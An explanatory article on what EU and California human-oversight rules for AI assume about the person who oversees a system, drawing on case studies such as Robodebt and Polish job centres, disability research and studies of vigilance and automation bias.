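# What human-oversight laws assume about the person who oversees AI

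## What do oversight laws require of the person who oversees an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system, judges its outputs and intervenes when needed. Lawmakers rely on it where software helps to make decisions about jobs, loans or medical diagnoses, because testing before release does not remove every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fields now treat oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that what it should involve is usually not specified. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, specifies some of what oversight should involve.

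Suppose a retail chain buys software that scores and ranks applicants for a store manager's post, and a recruiter checks the ranking before anyone is invited to interview. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. Under these, the software company is the provider, because it developed the system, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The recruiter is the overseer, a term the Act doesn't use. It refers instead to natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) to whom the deployer assigns oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a risky use, so the ranking tool is a high-risk system, meaning one whose use the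 Act lists as a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the recruiter disagrees with the ranking and invites the applicant ranked 212th, her decision is an override.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 mainly regulates the provider, because it concerns the system's design. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", which for the recruiter means the screen she works from.

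Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from normal use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants might have a function for putting rejected applicants back on the list, and its instructions might also tell employers to have somebody read a sample of the lowest-ranked CVs.

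Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking;
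- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The provider must make these things possible but does not have to ensure that the recruiter does them. The words "appropriate and proportionate" also mean that not every system needs all five. A stop button matters far less for a list of job applicants, where (c) and (d) matter most, than for a factory robot. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticise the list as a loose collection in which some items are highly concrete (the stop button) and others vague (understanding the system's limitations).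 They also point out that paragraph 4 covers the system's output but never mentions its input. A recruiter who cannot see which parts of a CV the software read is unlikely to notice that it skipped a page.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception is wide because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

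### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify any qualification, number of hours or staffing level. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice, so the retail chain could assign one recruiter or five to oversee the ranking tool. If one were plainly too few, the requirement of necessary support would give a court some basis for finding a breach.

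The rest of Article 26 places duties on the organisation rather than the overseer. The chain must use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it runs. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and alert the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. That last duty depends heavily on the recruiter, who will often be the only person in a position to notice the risk.

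In simple cases, it is fairly clear whether the provider or the employer is responsible. If the recruiter cannot tell from her screen what a score of 41 means, the provider has probably fallen short of Article 14. If she understands the score but her manager forbids her to depart from it, the employer has fallen short of Article 26(2). A separate provision, Article 16(l), covers accessibility for disabled people.

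Article 4, on AI literacy, also affects what the overseer knows. It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, and used to oblige them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the EU legislature weakened this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the burden on smaller firms in particular. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its *AI literacy* guidance that employers do not need standardised training, outside certification or an AI officer. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, especially if harm results, and recommends that organisations keep records of the measures they have taken.

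The omnibus did not change the rules on overseers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page reproduces the changes article by article and contains none to Article 14 or Article 26. Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have the competence. Article 4, the only one of these two duties that applies today, is weaker because it requires only that an employer make an effort.

### When the duties apply

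Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and education. For high-risk AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The legislature's reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Until there is one on oversight, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively" requires.

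Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market at the date of application only if their design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model, provided the design does not change significantly. A company that first sells a ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 14. Private employers who use the tool would seem to be exempt from Article 26(2) as well, since the exemption is for "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

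The Commission may also limit how far Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, apply to AI in products whose sectoral safety law offers equal or better protection. Article 26 is not among the provisions it may limit.

### Taking part in a decision and supervising it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, predates the AI Act. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On that wording, the restriction depends on whether a human takes part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human be able to intervene.

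Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference by comparing the person to a gate or a switch. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person is a switch if the process produces a decision by default, but they can prevent or change the result. For example, a recruiter is a gate if no invitation goes out until she clicks "approve", even if she clicks without thinking. She is a switch if the software sends the invitations at six o'clock unless she stops it.

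They argue that a gate can fail to protect applicants. A recruiter who approves hundreds of rankings without reading them hasn't supervised any of the decisions, despite taking part in all of them. Article 14 requires more than taking part, because the overseer must be prepared and actually able to intervene. A well-organised switch may therefore protect applicants better than a perfunctory gate. The *SCHUFA* case complicates the GDPR side too. In it, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though somebody else acts on the score. A ranking that a recruiter always follows might also count as one.

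A person can supervise an AI system without checking each decision as it is made. Baum and Laux distinguish watching the system live, reviewing its decisions afterwards, and setting limits in advance, such as barring it from rejecting anyone outright. If the software wrongly scores an applicant, only live supervision can change the outcome for that person, though later review can help future applicants.

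Baum and Laux then define human oversight as a switch role only, which fits the text of the Act imperfectly. Article 14(4)(b) gives special attention to systems that make recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". This describes a gate, and the recruiter with her "approve" button is such a person. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and warn that someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. One of their remedies is to spread oversight over several people. Gaube and colleagues propose a similar structure with three layers. In a hiring department, the recruiter would correct individual rankings as they come in, an analyst would compare invitation rates for men and women over several months, and a compliance officer would check the whole arrangement against the law.

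### California's test of human involvement

Rules elsewhere mix these approaches. Sterz and colleagues cite a review by Green of 41 policy documents from around the world. The review found both calls to limit solely automated decisions, as in the GDPR, and an emphasis on human discretion, as in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. California has since written a test that requires more of the human than being present.

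California's rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, in the words of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency's replies to public comments. They apply when a business uses the technology for a significant decision about someone. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the law firm Kegler Brown says, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

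| Rule | Overseer's knowledge | Overseer's time | Overseer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | The system's capacities and limits, the meaning of its output, automation bias; "necessary" competence and training | No figure; at most part of "necessary support" | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22, "solely" automated wording | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
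| California's automated-decision rules | How to interpret and use the output | No figure; enough, by implication, to analyse the output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision |

California's test is similar to Article 26(2) in content but has a very different effect. In the EU, the ranking tool stays in the high-risk category even when the recruiter oversees it, and her oversight is one of many obligations. In California, the employment law firm Littler advises its clients that adequate human involvement removes a tool from the automated-decision rules entirely. An employer there has a strong reason to say that its recruiter analyses every output, and the rule sets no minimum review time that would make this claim easy to check.

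### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 depends on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, offer a definition based on oversight's purpose of reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition that Sterz and colleagues list is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or the workplace routinely ignores overrides. The second condition is epistemic access. The overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it, but does not need perfect knowledge. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which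 includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication or an active seizure can also undermine self-control. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must truly want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overturns the system's high rankings of applicants of colour meets the other three conditions but not this one.

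An overseer's intentions can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must correct unfairness in an AI ranking but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people whose applications look weaker. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may also leave a bad output alone to avoid the report.

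Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A recruiter who could not change the ranking, or had no way to see that it was wrong, is therefore not morally responsible for the wrong done to the applicant. They caution against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger at the organisational level, where badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

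Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions therefore work better as a checklist than as a measure. The Act's text is strong on two of them, epistemic access and causal power. The overseer's ability to understand the system and interpret its output (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) supports epistemic access, as does the competence that Article 26(2) requires. The override and the stop button (Article 14(4)(d) and (e)) support causal power, as does the overseer's authority.

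Sterz and colleagues say that (d) and (e) also secure self-control, which seems generous, because having a stop button doesn't make an overseer alert enough to press it. The reminder about automation bias in (b) comes closer, but an overseer can be aware of the bias without being able to resist it, and Sterz and colleagues note that it is only one of many psychological influences on an overseer. They find little in the Act that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. They suggest that the heavy penalties in Article 99 encourage compliance, but those penalties are for infringements by operators, such as the provider and the retail chain, not by an employed recruiter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, says that interface designers cannot keep out people with bad motives, but that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.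 Sterz and colleagues also say that exhaustion and time pressure undermine effective oversight, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions them.

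## What kind of overseer do these laws take for granted, and who does the job?

A rule can depend on a condition that its text never mentions. If a building code requires a fire bell on every floor, the bell protects only people who can hear it. Asking what must be true of a person for a legal duty to achieve its purpose reveals such conditions. They are assumptions of the law even if no legislator held them as beliefs. The drafters of the AI Act may have thought hard about tired or deaf overseers, or not at all, but the protection fails either way when an overseer doesn't meet the condition.

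The table puts this question to each of the five abilities in Article 14(4), with the recruiter and her ranking tool in mind.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What must be true of the overseer | Assumption about |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system, monitor it, detect anomalies | She can see or hear the signs of a fault, is still attentive when one appears, and knows what normal output looks like | Perception, attention, expertise |
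| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She has enough attention and time left to act on the awareness | Attention, time |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She can read the score in the form in which the screen presents it, and knows the job well enough to judge it | Perception, expertise, tools |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | She has had time to form her own view, and her manager will accept it | Time, authority |
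| (e) Intervene or stop the system | She can find and operate the control before the harm occurs, and may use it | Time, authority, tools |

Article 26(2) turns two of these six assumptions, expertise and authority, into express duties, and Articles 14(1) and 16(l) partly cover tools. No specific wording covers perception, attention or time. For example, the ranking tool might mark doubtful scores in amber and sound ones in green, but Article 14(4) does not address a recruiter who cannot tell the two colours apart.

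Every rule assumes many things about the people who carry it out, such as that they are awake. An assumption matters only if it is often false, and reading the law is not enough to find that out.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's list

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve beliefs about oversight that its publisher, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), considers too optimistic, and illustrates each with a case. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper offers no legal interpretation of the AI Act, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as AI.

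Two of the twelve assumptions concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems work together: that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, that overseers have the authority to decide, that a human and a machine do better together, that overseers have adequate means to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The last three are that the overseer knows what to do, is able to do it and has fitting intentions, a condition the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues.

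Four of the six assumptions in the table appear here almost directly: attention, expertise, authority and tools. Time isn't among the twelve, but the EDPS discusses it in its recommendations. It points out that an overseer needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. On perception, the EDPS asks only whether the screen presents accurate and timely facts, not whether the overseer can see them.

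It does not discuss disabled overseers. One recommendation calls for an interface with a "clear, intuitive, and accessible design", but the explanation that follows is about reaction time, mental load and plain language. It warns that a display's colours can push an overseer towards hasty acceptance, but does not mention overseers who cannot distinguish those colours or who use a screen reader (software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille).

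For its list, the EDPS picked cases in which oversight had gone wrong, so they show that each belief can be false but not how often it is. Some cases also fit the beliefs only loosely. To illustrate missing authority, the EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise school grades in 2020, because an external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it. But that group was advising on a method, which is a different job from checking individual grades. The EDPS also reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure does not establish that the officers deferred to the tool, because officers who checked every case carefully would also agree 95% of the time with a tool that was right 95% of the time.

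An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, provides stronger evidence. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A recruiter may therefore have all six things in the table and still accept a discriminatory ranking.

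### Silence need not be an assumption

A defender of the Act can accept all of this and still deny that the Act assumes anything false. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so oversight is judged by whether it works. If a recruiter cannot catch errors because she has eleven seconds per applicant or cannot read the screen, nobody is overseeing the system effectively and the duty is unmet. On this reading, "effectively" already requires enough time and the ability to perceive what the system shows, so the Act need not list them.

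It also makes sense to leave the means open, because a radiologist with one scan and a technician beside a factory robot need different amounts of time, and a fixed number of minutes would be wrong for nearly everyone. The Act instead leaves the choice to the people closest to the system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that Article 9(5) obliges the provider to consider the context of use and the expertise it can expect of the deployer. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. Article 26(2) adds "necessary support", which is broad enough to cover rest breaks, a second reader or a smaller caseload.

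Article 14's mention of automation bias is perhaps the best evidence that the legislature did not imagine a flawless overseer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. During the drafting, the European Parliament also cited experiments and noted that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case.

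The reply explains well what the law means and refutes the charge that the drafters were simply naive, but it does less to ensure that anyone provides the conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors that psychologists associate with automation bias, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task difficulty, the interface and the social environment. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but it controls only the interface and the instructions, not the recruiter's shifts or caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, but the text refers only to remaining "aware".

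Corrêa and colleagues find a similar gap between the provider and the deployer. The provider identifies the oversight measures, often without knowing the workplace, and the Act doesn't oblige the two to cooperate before first use. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly mention organisational measures. Corrêa and colleagues argue that because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise oversight, deployers must also identify and test the tasks they give overseers. This interpretation would close part of the gap. The missing technical standard on oversight could add detail. In its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, identifies the draft standard as prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency.

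Judging oversight by its effect can also put disabled workers at a disadvantage. If the chain's recruiter is blind and the ranking tool doesn't work with her screen reader, the chain can restore effective oversight either by having the tool repaired or by giving the job to a sighted colleague. Article 14 alone allows either, so any protection for the recruiter has to come from accessibility and equality law.

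### The people who hold the role

Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to named people and trains them for. In their hospital example, an emergency clinician uses the AI tool to read brain scans while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Many workplaces have no such second person. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web, McClune (2026) writes that the overseer is usually someone the company already employed, or a former senior employee hired back as a contractor to supervise the software that replaced them. She gives no figures, but she cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

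Corrêa and colleagues call the individual overseer "the last and weakest link" in a chain that starts with the provider. Four groups of workers show what that position is like. Most used systems the AI Act did not cover at the time, and some of the software was too simple to count as AI, but they did the job that Article 14 now describes.

#### Employment advisers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work, but had stricter obligations. People in profiles I and III had fewer options. Jędrzej Niklas, a human rights researcher, explains the scoring in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. The software used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and length of unemployment,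 and gave each a score from 0 to 8. Some came from an interview in which advisers asked open-sounding questions but had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 options for a person's main obstacle to finding work. About 2% of people were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

The adviser was supposed to make the final decision. Niklas writes that many advisers treated the computer's answer as definitive, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that advisers had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. That figure may understate their discretion, because an adviser could change the profile by choosing a different answer during the interview, without recording an override.

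According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Places on employment programmes were also scarce, and an override could not create more. In 2011, before the reform, less than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any active employment programme.

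In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the same advisers and sorted the influences on their oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected this context. Her point is relevant to Article 14(4)(b) because a reminder about automation bias would have done little for an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

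#### Welfare staff in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records were annual, so the system often divided a year's earnings by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, and produced a debt she did not owe.

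Staff examined about 20,000 income discrepancies a year before automation, but under Robodebt the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for validating the debts but processed many without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded volume. In many other cases, no official examined the calculation before the letter went out, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful.

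The EDPS uses Robodebt to illustrate poor intentions, but it concedes that staff had only "theoretical power" to override, which seems to explain the failure better. An employee who hurries to meet a target may care a lot about the people affected. Management had removed the time and practical authority to act on that concern, and appealing to the employee's ethics would have restored neither. Even a careful check of the arithmetic would have missed the error, because the averaging method itself was wrong. To find the error, a worker needed payslips and permission to ask for them.

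#### Content moderators

Social media companies use automated systems to flag posts that may be harmful, and human moderators then decide what to remove. The companies subcontract much of this work. The EDPS notes that moderators often have seconds to judge each item, that the material includes graphic violence and child abuse, and that many moderators work without counselling or other mental health support.

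Pay varies by location. In 2019 *The Verge* reported that Facebook moderators working for the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $15 an hour. In 2022 *Time* found that some people doing similar work for the contractor Sama in Nairobi took home about $1.50 an hour. Companies rarely publish more recent figures. In April 2025 moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance to demand safer conditions.

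An overseer who had no impairment when hired can also become disabled by the work, and then need different tools or hours to continue. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health, in some cases by causing post-traumatic stress disorder.

#### Remote-assistance staff for driverless cars

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote-assistance agent. The agent looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. In February 2026 Waymo told US senators that it had about 70 such agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Roughly half worked in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. Senator Edward Markey objected that using staff abroad was a safety risk.

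One agent can oversee 43 cars only because each car's software determines when to request help, so the agent doesn't have to watch every car continuously. This kind of oversight therefore depends on the second belief on the EDPS's list, that a system will detect the cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person. If the car is wrong but its software registers high confidence, it sends no request, and even an alert, expert and well-equipped agent won't know that anything needs correcting.

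### How many workers differ from the assumed overseer

Disability is common, though estimates vary with the definition. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. Many are outside the workforce. In the United States, 22.7% of disabled people aged 16 and over had a job in 2024, compared with 65.5% of those without a disability, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Age explains part of the gap, since about half of the disabled group were 65 or older.

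The American survey counts people who report serious difficulty with things such as seeing, hearing, walking or concentrating. It misses many people who lack the sight or hearing needed to use a screen or notice an alarm. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimates that about 12% of workers have some hearing difficulty. Among people of northern European descent, about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, usually difficulty telling red from green. Few of them would call themselves disabled. In a control room staffed by 20 men of northern European descent, the chance that at least one has the deficiency is about 81%.

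Age-related changes in sight and hearing add to these numbers. Most people find it harder to focus on close text from their forties, and high-pitched sounds become harder to hear later. Workers aged 55 and over make up a little under a quarter of the US labour force. An employer that promotes experienced staff to oversee AI, as Article 26(2) seems to encourage, will tend to choose from this group.

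### The social model and situational impairment

A blind recruiter can read a ranking if the software labels its buttons and table cells so that her screen reader can announce them. If the table is unlabelled, she can't. Her eyesight is the same in both cases, but the software differs. The social model of disability separates these two factors, using "impairment" only for a feature of a person's body or mind and "disability" only for the disadvantage that results when others build the surroundings without people with impairments in mind. British disabled activists set out the idea in the 1970s, and the sociologist Mike Oliver named it in 1983. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a related view, in which disability results from the interaction between impairments and barriers.

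Under the social model of disability, if a deaf overseer misses an audible alarm, the fault lies in the alarm because it uses only sound. Critics such as the sociologist Tom Shakespeare reply that impairments such as chronic pain and fatigue can limit people in any surroundings. A better interface may save an overseer with multiple sclerosis some effort, but she may still need shorter shifts, which a software company cannot provide.

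Researchers in computing have extended the idea to people without a lasting impairment. In 2003 Andrew Sears and colleagues described "situationally-induced impairments", in which the environment or the task temporarily reduces what a person can do. Glare on a tablet makes a warning as hard to read as it would be for someone with low vision. A nurse in a noisy ward may miss the same alarm as a deaf colleague, and a recruiter at the end of a ten-hour day may lose her place in a long list, as someone with an attention disorder might at the start of the day. The idea is useful in practice because an alarm that also flashes and vibrates helps both nurses, and an employer who would not pay for it for one deaf employee may pay for it for the whole ward.

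The two situations share a barrier but little else. The nurse can hear again once she steps into the corridor. She has not had to disclose anything to her employer, and no one has turned her down for a job because of the noise. The remedies also differ. Stronger contrast helps a sighted person read a screen in glare, but it doesn't help a blind overseer, who needs the software to expose its content as text. A company that tests its tool only on sighted people in bright sunlight won't discover missing text labels.

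An experienced screen reader user may listen at several times the speed of ordinary speech and move through a well-built table quickly. A sighted worker whose display has failed has no such practice, so blindfolding sighted staff would be a poor test of whether a blind person could oversee the system.

Fatigue fits the comparison least well. Deafness limits what a person can hear but not her judgement, so a visual alarm can put a deaf overseer on equal terms with her colleagues. Tiredness can impair judgement, including the judgement of whether one is too tired to continue. A tired overseer may see the flashing light and still make the wrong decision, so she needs rest or someone to relieve her.

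## Can a person keep watch over a system that is usually right?

Even a rested overseer's attention can fail if she watches for long enough and very little happens. People become less likely to notice rare events as they spend longer on a task. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have studied it since the Second World War, when the task was watching a radar screen.

### Mackworth's clock

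In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps around a plain white background, and their only task was to spot its occasional double jumps. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour on a clock that ticked every second, or roughly one in every 150 ticks.

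Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour, so the air force shortened their shifts.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. This casts doubt on Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which relies on the overseer "remaining aware" of automation bias. A warning about bias is not quite the same as an appeal to concentrate, but neither changes the task.

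### Why detection falls

Some theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Others hold that watching is too easy, so the mind wanders. A third possibility is that watchers still notice the signals but become less willing to report the doubtful ones.

Signal detection theory helps to separate these explanations, and Gaube and colleagues use it to describe how people monitor AI systems. In this theory, every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Real faults give more evidence on average than normal events do. The watcher's sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The watcher reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

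Suppose a watcher starts with a d′ of 3 and a criterion 2 standard deviations above the average normal event. Three different changes could then reduce her detection rate by the same amount:

| State of the watcher | Real faults reported | Normal events reported as faults |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 2.3% |
| Less willing to report (criterion rises to 2.5) | 69% | 0.6% |
| Less able to tell faults from normal events (d′ falls to 2.5) | 69% | 2.3% |
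| Not attending for 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% |

Researchers therefore cannot identify the cause from the detection rate alone, a criticism that *Beyond detection rate* makes of much of the research. False alarms can help identify it, but watchers in these experiments raise very few.

That shortage has kept a dispute going for decades. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell during the watch, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. They concluded that this decline is real and occurs in many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues later objected that modern laboratory tasks are so easy that observers raise almost no false alarms. Since the false-alarm rate cannot drop below zero, a growing reluctance to report signals then looks like a loss of sensitivity.

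To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional "lures", such as animals without four legs, which caused false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, people still became less willing to report a target over time, but they did not get worse at telling targets from lures.

Newer studies mostly support a mixture of reluctance and lapses of attention. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a method that tracks how detection varies with the strength of the signal. The first study to use it found lower sensitivity, more reluctance and more lapses, but later studies found robust evidence only for the last two. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every setting, and they expect several causes to operate at once. In *Advances in vigilance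 research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still treated the reason for the decrement as an open question.

In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, people doing a simple reaction task said that their minds had drifted unintentionally on 42% of the occasions when the experimenters asked, and deliberately on another 26%. Mind-wandering increased from the first quarter of the task to the second and then levelled off. Detection also falls early in a watch, but the similar timing doesn't prove that mind-wandering caused people to miss signals.

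Klein and Feltmate also discuss the explanation that people begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the decrement comes from learning something true about the task. A recruiter who checks 200 sound scores in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

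### The rarer the error, the larger the share missed

The recruiter's task differs from Mackworth's in that an applicant's score stays on the screen until the recruiter moves on, while a double jump is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between classic vigilance tasks and the work of radiologists and airport screeners, who can look at an image for as long as they choose.

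People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures resembling X-rays of luggage and say whether each contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 16% when one in ten did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the figure for one in a hundred as 30%.

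Eye-tracking studies suggest how this happens. When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, which again suggests that they become less willing to report a target.

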